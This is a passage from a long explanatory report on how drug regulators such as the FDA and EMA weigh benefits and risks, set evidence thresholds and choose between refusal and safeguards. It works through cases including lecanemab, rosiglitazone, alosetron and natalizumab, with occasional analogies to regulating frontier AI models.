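Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, used this approach to calculate a threshold for each of 25 of the deadliest diseases in the United States. They aimed to weight each error by its harm to patients, and estimated the weights from public health statistics. Montazerhodjat and Lo had set out the full calculation in a working paper, *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2015).

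The working paper starts from an even chance that the drug works. Under that assumption, the expected cost of a trial and the decision that follows it is proportional to

c₁Nα + c₂Nβ + c₁n + γc₂Nn

The best trial design minimizes this loss function. N is the number of people with the disease, and n is the number of patients in each arm of the trial. The chance of approving an ineffective drug is α, the threshold, and the chance of refusing an effective one is β. The loss per person is c₁ for taking an ineffective drug with side effects and c₂ for going without an effective drug.

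The first two terms are the harm from a wrong approval and the harm from a wrong refusal. The third is the harm to trial participants who take a drug that does not work. The last is the harm from delay, since a larger trial keeps an effective drug from everyone with the disease for longer. Montazerhodjat and Lo set γ at 0.00004, so the delay from a trial with 1,000 patients in each arm counts as 4 percent of the harm of refusing an effective drug outright.

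For c₂ they used the severity of the disease, which they calculated from the U.S. Burden of Disease Study 2010:

severity = (deaths + years lived with disability) ÷ (deaths + people living with the disease)

The study weights each year of illness from 0, for no loss of health, to 1, equivalent to death. Mild anemia has a weight of 0.005, and terminal cancer without medication 0.519. On the resulting scale, pancreatic cancer has a severity of 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05. Montazerhodjat and Lo applied the same formula to the adverse effects of medical treatment in general and got 0.07, which they used as c₁ for every drug. Refusing an effective drug for pancreatic cancer therefore does about ten times as much harm per person as approving an ineffective one. For prostate cancer, refusing an effective drug does less harm than approving an ineffective one.

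| Disease | Severity | Patients in each arm of the best trial | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 1,633 | 8.1% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 1,845 | 5.1% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 2,387 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% |

For 20 of the 25 diseases, the best threshold was looser than the conventional 2.5 percent. In the published version, Isakov and colleagues put the best threshold at 23.9 to 27.8 percent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 percent for prostate cancer. They conclude that the conventional threshold is much too strict for terminal illnesses that have no treatments and somewhat too lenient for less deadly ones.

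### Objections to the calculation

A looser threshold would change which drugs companies test. Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2023), in *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science*, put the cost of late-stage trials at $50 million and consider drugs that would earn $1 billion or more if approved. With a threshold of 27.9 percent, a company could expect about $279 million from testing a $1 billion drug it knew to be useless. Companies have plenty of candidates, since they abandon an estimated 30,000 compounds for every one that reaches the last phase of trials. If they began testing these compounds, the assumption that half of tested drugs work would no longer hold.

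To prevent this, the threshold must stay below the cost of the trial divided by the profit from approval, which is 5 percent in the example. Bates and colleagues recommend a quarter of that ratio, so that at most a quarter of approved drugs would be ineffective. Their model leaves out other deterrents, such as lawsuits and insurers that refuse to pay for doubtful drugs, so the danger may be smaller than they calculate.

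The problem can arise even at thresholds close to the conventional one. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (2022) examines a rule looser than the FDA's normal practice, under which a drug passes if either of two trials succeeds. It puts the chance of approving a placebo at 4.94 percent. If the trials cost $50 million, testing a placebo would be profitable once approval was worth slightly more than $1 billion. Companies may also adjust how much evidence they collect. In the model in *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (2025), loosening the threshold can make a drug less likely to pass if the cost of gathering evidence rises faster than the expected revenue.

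The conventional 2.5 percent threshold also understates how much evidence the FDA usually demands. As Bates and colleagues point out, the agency usually wants two successful trials, or one with a much stronger result. A useless drug has only about one chance in 1,600 of passing two independent trials at 2.5 percent each, which is stricter than the best threshold for any of the 25 diseases, including prostate cancer. This strengthens the finding that the FDA is too strict on the deadliest diseases, but the finding that it is too lenient on milder ones holds only if it approves drugs on a single trial at the conventional threshold. Bates and colleagues think the agency should relax its standard for typical drugs and tighten it for the most profitable ones.

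The model's estimates of harm are also crude. It assumes that refusing an effective drug leaves each patient with the whole burden of the disease, so a drug that adds a few weeks of life counts as much as a cure. It also uses the same figure for every drug's side effects, although Montazerhodjat and Lo suggest replacing this figure with results from earlier trials. The severity score for each disease is an average across patients. Prostate cancer has a low score partly because many men live with it for years under existing treatments, but a man whose cancer no longer responds to them is in a much worse position.

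Small changes in the starting assumptions can greatly change the best threshold. Raising the assumed chance that a pancreatic cancer drug works from 50 to 60 percent raises the best threshold from 27.9 to 51.2 percent. At any threshold above 50 percent, a drug can pass even if the patients who took it did slightly worse than those on placebo. The regulator would then be relying mainly on its prior belief in the drug and hardly on the trial. *Statistical Significance Revisited* (2026) concludes that such cost calculations are unworkable or of little value in many practical situations.

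Montazerhodjat and Lo do not want the FDA to apply their thresholds mechanically. They propose that an advisory board of patient representatives, perhaps joined by doctors and industry, estimate how much harm each of the two errors does. FDA officials would still make the decision. Their analysis gives a good reason to accept weaker evidence for deadlier diseases, but the exact percentages depend too much on the assumptions to serve as a rule.

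### Unproven benefits and unseen harms

The FDA must refuse a drug that lacks substantial evidence of effectiveness, even if its estimated benefits outweigh its risks or it shows no sign of serious harm. Suppose the trial of the invented blood thinner was small, and the true effect could be anything from 2 additional strokes to 22 strokes prevented per 1,000 patients. The best estimate is still 10 prevented, so the weighted balance is still +2.5. But the company has not shown that the drug prevents any strokes, so the FDA would have to refuse it.

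The FDA considers studies of what risks patients would accept, but these studies cannot make up for a lack of substantial evidence that a medicine works. For a serious disease with few treatments, the agency may accept smaller trials or more uncertainty about the size of the benefit. It still requires proof of a benefit, though under accelerated approval that can be proof of an effect on a surrogate endpoint.

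Regulators can take a possible harm into account before it is proved, because a trial can easily miss a rare side effect. When no patient in a trial has a given side effect, a standard rule of thumb puts its highest plausible rate at three divided by the number of patients. If none of 1,500 treated patients has liver failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 500. In the blood thinner example, this would mean up to 2 cases per 1,000 patients, which could reduce the balance from +2.5 to +0.5 if liver failure is as bad as a stroke. The FDA can ask for more trials before approval, or approve the drug with warnings and require further studies. It is less willing to accept this uncertainty when the disease is not serious and other treatments exist.

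### Whose benefits and risks count

Regulators mainly weigh a drug's benefits and risks across the whole group of patients who would take it. The FDA may refuse a drug that some well-informed patients would gladly take if it expects the drug to do more harm than good across the group and nobody can tell in advance who will benefit. If doctors can identify the patients who will benefit, the agency can approve the drug for them alone. It does not consider the drug's price or its value to the wider economy.

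European law defines risk more broadly, because the 2001 directive also counts risks to public health. An authority can therefore consider risks to people who never take the medicine. This makes little difference for most medicines. A blood pressure pill, for example, has hardly any effect on the health of anyone but the patient.

Vaccines are a partial exception because they may also protect people who did not receive them, by making vaccinated people less likely to infect others. The FDA considers disease transmission when it reviews vaccines and other drugs for communicable diseases. It also accepts less risk from a vaccine than from a treatment, because the people who receive vaccines are usually healthy.

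Opioid painkillers can harm people other than the patient, such as a child who finds the pills or a relative who misuses them. The FDA includes these risks in its assessment, and Congress has recognized its authority to do so. These would be additional harms in the weighted formula, each with its own weight, although the company's trials would provide little evidence of how often they occur.

Antibiotics can also harm people other than the patient. Each course gives bacteria an opportunity to become resistant, and the resulting infections may affect others years later. Regulators can treat this as a risk to public health, but they can rarely estimate how much resistance one new product will cause. The FDA requires antibiotic labels to carry advice that doctors use the drugs only for proven or strongly suspected bacterial infections. The European Parliament's *Union code relating to medicinal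 products for human use* (2024), its first position on reforming medicines law, linked public health threats to the health of animals and ecosystems.

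## When do regulators refuse a medicine instead of adding safeguards?

Regulators usually judge a medicine together with the restrictions that would apply to its use, rather than choosing between refusal and safeguards. They refuse it if no workable set of restrictions would make the benefits outweigh the risks. They also refuse it if the company has not shown that it works, since restrictions can reduce harm but can't make a medicine effective.

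The developer of a frontier model would also come to a regulator with safeguards already in place. The most relevant medical decisions are therefore those in which the company proposed restrictions and the regulator still kept the drug off the market.

### Judging a drug with its restrictions

Since 2007 the FDA has been able to require a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS), a safety program that the company must run as a condition of selling the drug. Under the U.S. Code's *Risk evaluation and mitigation strategies*, the agency may require one when the drug's benefits would not outweigh its risks without it. The agency must consider the number of likely users, the seriousness of the disease, the expected benefit, the length of treatment and the severity of the side effects.

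A mild REMS may involve only a leaflet for patients or letters to doctors. Under the strictest measures, called "elements to assure safe use", the FDA can require prescribers to have special training, pharmacies to be certified, the drug to be given only in hospitals, or each patient to take a laboratory test, undergo monitoring or join a registry. It may impose these elements only on a drug that "can be approved only if, or would be withdrawn unless" the company adopts them, so without them the FDA would refuse or withdraw the drug.

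The U.S. Code allows these elements only for drugs that companies have already shown to be effective, so a company cannot offer tight controls in place of proof that its drug works. The controls must also not unduly burden patients' access, especially for people who are seriously ill or live far from medical care. A program that would make a drug safe in theory could still fail this test because few of the intended patients could complete it.

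The company must assess its program after 18 months, after three years and in the seventh year. If the program does not work, the FDA can treat this as new safety information, as it would a newly discovered side effect, and require changes.

In the EU, a company submits a risk management plan with its application, describing the known risks, the gaps in knowledge and the proposed precautions. EMA's committee assesses the plan along with the trials and can recommend making some of the precautions conditions of the authorization. One of the strictest is a controlled access program, under which doctors can give the medicine only to patients who meet set criteria. *Risk minimisation measures for medicines*, a British guidance document, reserves these programs for medicines that significantly benefit patients who meet the criteria but carry significant risks for those who don't.

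Most strict controls work by selecting patients, so they are of little use if nobody can find a group that the drug helps. Makena, an injection to prevent premature birth, was in this position after its confirmatory trial failed. The FDA could have limited it to specialist clinics, but the women treated there would still have had no demonstrated benefit.

### Lecanemab

Lecanemab, sold as Leqembi, is an antibody that removes amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. The Japanese company Eisai applied for EU authorization in January 2023, relying mainly on one trial of 1,795 people with early Alzheimer's. On an 18-point dementia scale, where a higher score means greater impairment, the average score rose over 18 months by 1.21 points with lecanemab and 1.66 with placebo.

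The drug can cause swelling and small bleeds in the brain. Most patients who have them notice nothing, but a few have seizures or large hemorrhages. The risk is greatest in people with two copies of a gene variant called ApoE4, which also makes Alzheimer's disease more likely. In the trial, 32.6 percent of treated patients with two copies had swelling, compared with 12.6 percent of all treated patients.

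As safeguards, Eisai had proposed scanning patients' brains before treatment and again before the 5th, 7th and 14th infusions. Those whose first scan showed signs of fragile blood vessels would not get the drug, and the rest would carry a card to warn other doctors. According to EMA's *Assessment report Leqembi* (2024), a panel of neurologists and patient representatives doubted that most of these measures would work in ordinary practice.

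The panel agreed that many countries might be unable to provide the scans. It also worried about how patients on lecanemab would be treated for a stroke. Emergency doctors often give stroke patients a drug that dissolves clots, but one trial patient on lecanemab had died after receiving such a drug. A patient who cannot speak cannot tell the doctors about the treatment, and the panel doubted that patients would always be able to show the card.

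The panel also considered the benefit too small to matter to patients. The groups differed by 0.45 points, while the smallest difference patients would notice was about one point. EMA asked for a more pessimistic analysis that assumed the worst outcome for people who dropped out, and the difference fell to 0.25 points. On 25 July 2024 the committee recommended refusal by consensus because the effect did not outweigh the safety concerns.

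Eisai asked for a re-examination and narrowed its application to patients with one copy of ApoE4 or none. It excluded the 274 participants with two copies from its analysis. On 14 November 2024 the committee recommended approval for this smaller group. The figures for the two populations come from the assessment report and EMA's (2024) explanation of the decision.

| | All trial patients (refused) | One or no copy of ApoE4 (approved) |
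|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,795 | 1,521 |
| Brain swelling, lecanemab | 12.6% | 8.9% |
| Brain swelling, placebo | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Brain bleeding, lecanemab | 16.9% | 12.9% |
| Brain bleeding, placebo | 8.9% | 6.8% |
| Rise in dementia score, lecanemab | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| Rise in dementia score, placebo | 1.66 | 1.75 |

Subtracting the placebo rates gives the harm the drug itself probably causes. The restriction reduced the extra swelling from 10.9 to 7.6 percentage points and the extra bleeding from 8.0 to 6.1. The difference in dementia scores rose slightly, to 0.53 points, still only about half of what the panel considered noticeable. These changes are modest for a reversal from unanimous refusal to approval, which suggests the case was already close.

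The committee also relied on new controls. Under the controlled access program, doctors have to register and enter each patient in a central system, along with the result of the gene test and a brain scan, before the first infusion. A registry study must include every patient treated in the EU.

Sixteen members signed a dissenting opinion. They accepted that the program could help doctors select the right patients and inform them of the risks. But they objected that correctly selected patients would still suffer swelling and bleeding, and treated patients in the restricted group had died. They added that a registry may reveal harm but does not prevent it. Their argument is strong for the individual patient, but the program can still improve the balance of benefits and risks across the treated population by excluding those at the highest risk.

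Before accepting the advice, the European Commission asked the committee to look at newer safety data, and the committee answered in February 2025 that its opinion could stand. The Commission authorized the drug on 15 April 2025, according to EMA. The next safety review, in EMA's *Scientific conclusions and grounds for the variation to the terms* (2026), covered the six months to July 2025, during which the company received reports of three fatal brain hemorrhages. The committee left the benefit-risk balance unchanged and had the package leaflet amended. It had already counted such deaths as a possible result of treatment when it recommended approval.

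The FDA had reached a different decision based on the same trial. In July 2023, it fully approved lecanemab, including for patients with two copies of the gene, with a prominent warning on the label but no REMS.

### Rosiglitazone

On 23 September 2010, the European Medicines Agency recommended suspending the authorization of GSK's diabetes drug rosiglitazone, sold as Avandia, while the US Food and Drug Administration kept it on the market for a small group of patients. GSK confirmed both decisions in a statement that day.

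Rosiglitazone lowers blood sugar but makes the body retain fluid, which can lead to heart failure. In 2007 the American cardiologist Steven Nissen and a colleague pooled 42 trials and estimated that the drug increased the odds of a heart attack by 43 percent. Two more studies appeared in June 2010. One updated Nissen's analysis, and the other, led by David Graham of the FDA, compared elderly Americans taking rosiglitazone with others taking pioglitazone, a closely related drug. The rosiglitazone users had more strokes, more heart failure and more deaths, but not significantly more heart attacks.

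By contrast, a trial called RECORD had followed about 4,400 patients and found no overall increase in deaths or hospital stays from heart disease compared with older diabetes drugs. But GSK had sponsored the trial, and the doctors knew which drug each patient was taking, which could have influenced the events they reported. In July 2010, 12 of the FDA's 33 advisers voted to withdraw rosiglitazone, 10 voted for restrictions and stronger warnings, 10 supported warnings at most, and one abstained.

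The two agencies had much the same evidence, but Europe had already restricted rosiglitazone more tightly. According to EMA's *European Medicines Agency recommends suspension of Avandia, Avandamet and Avaglim* (2010), Europe had allowed the drug only as a second-line treatment since 2000 and had never allowed it for patients with heart failure. It later added restrictions for people with narrowed heart arteries. By 2010 EMA's committee could not think of any further measure that would reduce the risk. In the United States, doctors could still prescribe the drug as a first-line treatment, so the FDA had restrictions left to try.

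The FDA restricted rosiglitazone to patients who were already doing well on it, or who could not take pioglitazone and could not control their blood sugar with other drugs. Under the REMS, doctors and patients had to enroll, and ordinary pharmacies stopped supplying the drug. For most Americans with diabetes, this had almost the same effect as a suspension.

FDA officials also had more doubts about the evidence of harm. They ordered an independent team to re-examine each patient's data from RECORD. EMA instead left the next step to the company, which could get the suspension lifted by providing convincing data that the benefits outweighed the risks for some group of patients. The different starting points probably explain more than the different scientific judgments, because the European committee gave its starting point as the reason. But a committee as doubtful as the FDA's officials might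 have left the existing restrictions in place.

The independent team largely confirmed the original RECORD result. In November 2013 the FDA removed most of the restrictions, and in December 2015 it ended the REMS. By then few doctors wanted to prescribe the drug, and it never returned to the European market.

The later analysis makes the European decision look more cautious than the heart attack risk required. It does not show that the decision was wrong, because RECORD compared rosiglitazone with older drugs, not with pioglitazone, the obvious replacement. European patients lost access to one of several diabetes drugs. An unnecessary suspension would have done much more harm if they had had no alternative.

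### Two drugs that came back

Alosetron, sold as Lotronex, treats women with irritable bowel syndrome whose main symptom is diarrhea. The FDA approved it in February 2000. By 10 November the agency had received reports of 70 serious cases, some of them fatal. Of these, 49 involved ischemic colitis, a loss of blood flow that damages the bowel, and 21 involved severe complications of constipation.

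The FDA offered the manufacturer, Glaxo Wellcome, a restricted distribution program as a safeguard that would have kept alosetron available to severely affected patients. The company declined and withdrew the drug that month.

Patients then campaigned to get the drug back. According to *Bowel drug to go back on market*, they wrote, telephoned and testified in public, and the company, by then part of GlaxoSmithKline, submitted a new application in December 2001. The FDA approved it on 7 June 2002. CBS News called this unprecedented for a drug withdrawn on safety grounds.

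The safety record had not improved. By March 2002 the FDA had reports of 84 cases of ischemic colitis and 113 of serious constipation. These cases involved 137 hospital admissions, 45 operations and four deaths. Estimates put the risk of ischemic colitis at about 3 in 1,000 women over six months. The FDA changed its conditions because it now had a better idea of who needed the drug enough to accept that risk.

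FDA's *Lotronex (alosetron hydrochloride) Information* describes the narrower indication, which limited the drug to women with severe symptoms, generally lasting six months or more. Doctors first had to rule out other bowel disorders. The starting dose was half the old one, and patients signed an agreement with their doctor and had to stop taking the drug at the first sign of either complication. These women stood to benefit much more than someone with mild symptoms, and their risk of harm was probably no higher.

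The advocacy group Public Citizen, which had petitioned for alosetron's removal in August 2000, objected to its return. Public Citizen's *Allowing Lotronex Back on the Market Will Endanger Patients* argued that the program was too lax, that the company had not shown the new dose to be effective, and that a company with sales to protect should not supervise its own restrictions. The concern about supervision had some basis, since doctors could join the program simply by stating that they were qualified and agreeing to educate patients and report side effects. In 2010, the FDA replaced the program with a REMS that required training and enrollment for prescribers. An AI company that decides which customers may use its most dangerous capabilities has a similar conflict of interest.

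Natalizumab, sold as Tysabri, is an antibody for multiple sclerosis. The FDA granted it accelerated approval in November 2004, based on the first year of results from two-year trials. In February 2005 its makers, Biogen Idec and Elan, suspended sales after two trial patients developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML) and one of them died. PML is a viral brain infection that often kills or severely disables patients. The makers soon found a third case, also fatal, in a patient who had taken the drug for Crohn's disease, a bowel disorder.

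This time there was new evidence about both the drug's risks and its benefits. Neurologists examined the records of more than 3,000 people who had taken natalizumab in trials and found no further confirmed cases of PML, which put the risk at about 1 in 1,000 over a year and a half. The completed trial showed that the drug reduced relapses by about two-thirds. Over two years, 17 percent of treated patients had a lasting increase in disability, compared with 29 percent on placebo. The three patients with PML had also taken other drugs that act on the immune system, so doctors could avoid at least one suspected cause.

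In March 2006 the FDA's advisers voted unanimously in favor of returning natalizumab to the market, and in June the agency allowed sales to resume. Patients could not take it with other multiple sclerosis drugs, and they could generally take it only after other treatments had failed. Doctors, pharmacies and infusion centers had to register, and staff had to check each patient for new symptoms before every infusion.

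None of these controls could identify in advance who would develop PML. A blood test for antibodies to the virus became available in the United States in 2012. In later data, the risk was below 1 in 10,000 for patients without the antibodies and about 1 in 90 for those who had them, had previously taken drugs that suppress the immune system, and had used natalizumab for more than two years. The 2006 controls had kept the drug in use long enough for researchers to learn this, which a permanent withdrawal would have prevented.

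### Where restrictions stop being enough

Safeguards failed with hydroxyethyl starch, an infusion that replaces lost blood volume. European regulators restricted its use in 2013 because it increased kidney damage and deaths in critically ill patients and those with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Two studies later found that doctors were still giving it to these patients. The Bulgarian Drug Agency's *PRAC recommends suspending hydroxyethyl-starch solutions for infusion from the market* reported that EMA's safety committee concluded the restrictions had not worked well enough.

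In June 2018, national regulators again chose safeguards over suspension. According to EMA's *Hydroxyethyl starch solutions* (2018), they kept the infusions on the market on condition that companies trained doctors, controlled hospitals' access and put warnings on the packaging. EMA considered compliance with these measures critical to keeping the benefits greater than the risks, and the companies had to study whether hospitals complied. Hospitals still used the infusions outside the restrictions. The safety committee again recommended suspension in EMA's *PRAC recommends suspending hydroxyethyl-starch solutions for infusion from the market* (2022).

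The effect of poor compliance can be put into a simple formula. If a share p of all patients who receive a drug should not have received it, the overall balance is

B = (1 − p) × B_in + p × B_out

B_in is the balance for patients who meet the criteria, and B_out is the balance for those who do not. In the earlier blood thinner example, with the higher weight for bleeds, B_in was +8 per 1,000 patients who had already had a stroke, and B_out was about −8.7 per 1,000 other patients. The overall balance stays positive until p reaches 48 percent, so the drug would still do more good than harm despite a good deal of careless prescribing. Restrictions have to work better when a drug does more harm to the patients they exclude. If those patients were much more vulnerable and B_out were −72, the balance would turn negative once p passed 10 percent.

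Even perfect compliance does not solve the problem of harm that nobody can predict in an individual patient. According to the July 2024 assessment of lecanemab, doctors could monitor for swelling but could not predict or prevent it. The gene test reduces this uncertainty but does not remove it. But alosetron and natalizumab both returned while doctors still could not tell which patients would be harmed. Their controls depended on early symptoms, which gave doctors a chance to stop treatment in time. This was much harder with rosiglitazone, because the first sign of trouble could be a heart attack.

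If patients already have another treatment, regulators have to consider what the drug adds, which may be very little. Pioglitazone controlled blood sugar about as well as rosiglitazone, so even an uncertain extra heart risk from rosiglitazone was a good reason to prefer pioglitazone. The FDA restricted rosiglitazone to people for whom pioglitazone was not an option. Alosetron and natalizumab also returned to the market mainly for patients for whom other treatments had not worked.

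An alternative can also lose its advantage when new risks emerge. In June 2011, nine months after the European suspension of rosiglitazone, France suspended an alternative, pioglitazone, because evidence linked it to bladder cancer. EMA kept pioglitazone on the market elsewhere in the EU with new warnings and advice on selecting patients.

The lack of an alternative does not guarantee approval either. No drug available in the EU slowed Alzheimer's disease when the committee first refused lecanemab, and the committee accepted that patients needed one. It refused because the benefit was small and the proposed safeguards looked hard to carry out. With natalizumab, by contrast, regulators could weigh a large benefit against the risk of a rare and sometimes fatal infection, even before anyone could predict who would get it.

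## How often are medicines refused, and what do refusals prevent and cost?

Formal refusals are rare. In 2025 EMA's committee issued 104 positive opinions on new applications and 7 negative ones. But companies withdrew another 22 applications, and they had abandoned many more drugs before applying. Drugs that fail for good usually do so because nobody has shown that they work, and less often because they have been proven dangerous. It is much harder to say whether preventing harm in this way justifies delaying useful drugs, and economists and doctors have argued about it for more than fifty years.

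### Counting refusals

According to counts in EMA's *Human medicines in 2025* (2026), the committee gave negative opinions on 6 percent of the applications it decided. The total includes 51 positive opinions for generics and biosimilars, which are versions of medicines already on the market. Without those, the share is 7 out of 60, or about 12 percent.

Most withdrawn applications also count as failures. EMA's *Key figures in 2025* lists 20 withdrawals, though it may leave out applications that companies withdrew after an opinion. In most cases, according to the report, the data were insufficient to support an authorization. If all withdrawals count as failures, roughly a fifth of applications failed.

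If a company withdraws an application that is likely to be refused, the case may not be counted as a refusal. This happened with arimoclomol, a drug for a rare brain disease. EMA's committee told the drug's Danish developer that approval was unlikely to be recommended, according to Citeline's *Uncertain Future For Orphazyme After Arimoclomol Snub In Europe*. The company withdrew the application in March 2022. A new owner applied again, and the committee formally turned the drug down in 2026.

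Negative opinions can also be reversed, or the maker can withdraw its application during re-examination. Of the seven from 2025, the opinion on Rezurock, for a complication of transplants, became positive in January 2026. The maker of Jelrix, a treatment for damaged knee cartilage, withdrew its application during re-examination. EMA reported in March 2026 that the application for the Alzheimer's drug blarcamesine had also been withdrawn at that stage.

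Far more drugs disappear before anyone applies. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an American trade association, followed drugs through development in *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020* (2021). It estimated the share that passed each of the three phases of human trials and then the FDA's review:

0.520 × 0.289 × 0.578 × 0.906 ≈ 0.079

About 8 percent of drugs that entered human trials reached the American market. Drugs passed the regulator's review more often than any earlier stage. More than 70 percent of drugs that reached the second phase, usually the first real test of whether a drug works, went no further. Companies would have dropped some of these under any law because they were poisonous or had no market, but might have sold others if they had not needed permission. These figures don't show how many drugs belong in each group, so they can't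 be used to measure the effect of requiring approval, but they do show that counting refusals misses most of it.

### Unproven benefit or proven danger?

EMA publishes its reasons for each negative opinion. In 2025 it turned down atropine eye drops for short-sighted children because three main studies, with about 1,000 children between them, had not shown that the drops worked. It also turned down Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, after a trial in 125 children. The treated group did better than the placebo group by 0.65 points on a 34-point movement scale, a difference that may be due to chance. Many treated children produced the shortened muscle protein that the therapy was designed to supply, but EMA could not link the amount of protein to better movement. Earlier that year, two teenage patients had died of liver failure after receiving Elevidys, but EMA's stated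 reasons concern only the lack of proven benefit.

Trial records suggest that unproven benefit also led to the negative opinions on three other products. Pridopidine, for Huntington's disease, missed the main goal of its largest trial. Blarcamesine missed one of its two main goals, an effect on patients' ability to manage daily life. The main study of Rezurock compared two doses of the drug with each other and had no placebo group. The remaining products are Jelrix and Kinselby, a drug for two blood cancers that affect the skin. Even if EMA had refused both purely on safety grounds, unproven benefit would account for most of the year's negative opinions.

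The atropine case also shows how much the decision depends on the company's evidence rather than the substance. That same spring, EMA recommended approving Ryjunea, another firm's atropine drop for children whose short-sightedness is getting worse. It contains 0.1 milligrams per milliliter, the same as the weaker of the two refused strengths, and Ophthalmology Times Europe reported that the approval rested on that firm's late-stage trial. Refusing the first product therefore deprived patients of very little.

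A count of final refusals probably understates how often regulators worry about safety. EMA's committee first rejected Eli Lilly's donanemab (Kisunla), an Alzheimer's drug similar to lecanemab, amid safety concerns. It reversed that decision in July 2025 (Moran, 2025, *CHMP rejects Sarepta's Elevidys, changes mind on Lilly's Kisunla*), and the authorization excludes patients with two copies of the ApoE4 gene. Kisunla now counts among the 104 positive opinions. As with lecanemab, a company can often answer a safety objection by excluding the patients at greatest risk, but this doesn't answer an objection that the drug is unproven.

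American data fit this explanation. Sacks and colleagues, most of them FDA staff, examined all 302 applications for drugs with new active ingredients that companies first submitted between 2000 and 2012. Their study, *Scientific and Regulatory Reasons for Delay and Denial of FDA Approval of Initial Applications for New Drugs* (2014), found that the FDA approved half of them at the first attempt and 222, or 74 percent, in the end. The 71 that needed more than one attempt took a median of 435 days longer. The FDA could object to both the efficacy and the safety of the same drug:

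| FDA's objection to the first application | Drugs never approved (80) | Drugs approved later (71) |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | 61 (76%) | 28 (39%) |
| Safety | 43 (54%) | 37 (52%) |

Safety objections were about equally common in both groups, so unlike efficacy objections, they did little to distinguish a delay from a lasting failure. The safety row also includes applications with too little safety data, so it overstates how often drugs were shown to be dangerous. The figures are historical, and some of the 80 drugs may have been approved after the study ended.

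Sacks and colleagues had access to the FDA's complete response letters, which the agency kept confidential at the time. The public had to rely on the companies, which were a poor source. In the *BMJ*, Lurie and colleagues (2015), also at the FDA, compared 61 such letters with the companies' press releases. In seven letters, the FDA reported higher death rates among treated patients, and only one of the corresponding press releases mentioned this.

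In July 2025 the FDA published about 200 letters refusing approval, dated 2020 to 2024. In September it added 89 more recent ones and promised to release new letters promptly. Many letters in the first batch concern manufacturing or factory faults, which a company can often correct without another trial. But every drug in that batch later won approval, so those letters can't show why drugs fail permanently. The second batch is a better guide because it covers applications that are still pending or were withdrawn, though the reasons for refusal are mixed there too. In July 2025 the FDA told Replimune that the trial of its melanoma treatment was not adequate and well controlled, while its letter to Ultragenyx about a gene therapy for a fatal childhood disease concerned manufacturing.

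The claim that medicines are refused because their benefit is unproven is largely true of drugs that never reach the market, but only partly true of first refusals in the United States. Many of those refusals involve manufacturing or safety objections, which companies often overcome.

### Two drugs that only the FDA approved

In 2026 EMA's committee gave negative opinions on two drugs that Americans could already buy. Both drugs were for rare, life-threatening diseases. Both companies asked for a re-examination, and the committee upheld its opinions.

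Arimoclomol is a drug for Niemann-Pick disease type C, an inherited disorder in which fats build up in the brain and other organs. About 1,000 people in Europe have the disease. The main trial gave arimoclomol or placebo for a year to 50 patients aged 2 to 18, most of whom were also taking miglustat, an older drug for the disease. Doctors scored the patients' walking, swallowing, thinking, speech and fine movement. According to EMA's *Refusal of the marketing authorisation for Meplyffa (arimoclomol)* (2026), the way the company had handled and analyzed the data made the results unreliable, and the drug had no visible effect on walking or thinking. Patients who also took miglustat seemed to benefit, but EMA gave this little weight because the trial had not shown an effect in the patients as a whole.

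The FDA had also turned arimoclomol down at first, saying it needed more data. It approved the drug in September 2024 for use with miglustat, relying on a revised scale that left out thinking and on the miglustat patients, the subgroup EMA would not rely on. One argument for the FDA's position is that doctors would in practice prescribe the two drugs together, so this subgroup is the one that matters. An argument for EMA's is that a company allowed to choose its patients and scale after seeing the results has several chances to find an effect that isn't there. RTTNews' *Zevra Shares Fall As EU Panel Issues Negative Opinion On Arimoclomol* (2026) reported that the committee repeated its negative opinion in November and that the Commission had 67 days to decide.

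Narsoplimab, sold in America as Yartemlea, treats a complication of stem cell transplants in which clots form in small blood vessels and damage organs. All 28 adults in the main study received the drug. The company, Omeros, added results from patients treated outside trials and reported a threefold improvement in survival compared with similar patients who had not received the drug.

EMA's *Refusal of the marketing authorisation for Yartemlea (narsoplimab)* (2026) lists several objections. The study had no comparison group and patients were also taking other medicines, so nobody could tell what had caused any improvement. The company had changed the study while it was under way. Published studies of other treatments showed similar results, and the survival comparison could not reliably make up for these gaps. There were also too few data to judge the dose or safety in children. EMA does not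 claim that narsoplimab had proved harmful.

The FDA also found deficiencies in the application at first, but approved the drug in December 2025 after Omeros resubmitted it. When the European committee confirmed its opinion in October 2026, Omeros complained that the outside experts it consulted had recommended reviewing individual patients' data, and that the committee had not given them those data. This account comes from a company with an interest in the outcome. If it is accurate, the complaint has some force, because the survival comparison depends on how similar the two groups of patients were.

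The two refusals have different immediate effects on patients. Zevra, which owns arimoclomol, intends to keep supplying eligible patients who already receive it through special access programs, which had 89 patients in Europe in mid-2025. Omeros plans to end its free program because of demand in the United States, though it will let current patients finish their treatment and is seeking paid access for individual patients. Europe has no authorized drug for the condition that Omeros's drug targets. The two agencies disagree about whether the drugs work, so it is unclear whether the refusals deprive patients of an effective treatment or spare them a useless one.

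### How often the agencies agree

Such disagreements are unusual. In *A Comparison of EMA and FDA Decisions for New Drug Marketing Applications 2014–2016* (2020), Kashoki and colleagues, from both agencies, compared decisions on 107 new drugs. The agencies agreed on whether to approve in 91 to 98 percent of cases, depending on how one counts. When they differed, it was most often because they had drawn different conclusions about efficacy, and next most often because the companies had given them different data.

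This sounds like strong confirmation that the two agencies apply the same standard, but much of the agreement would arise anyway because both approve most of what they see. Suppose that each approved 95 percent of applications and chose them at random. They would still agree in

0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5 percent

of cases. The useful question is how often one agency approves a drug that the other has refused, and with so few refusals a sample of 107 can't answer it precisely. The study also leaves out drugs that a company submitted to only one agency, perhaps because it expected the other to say no.

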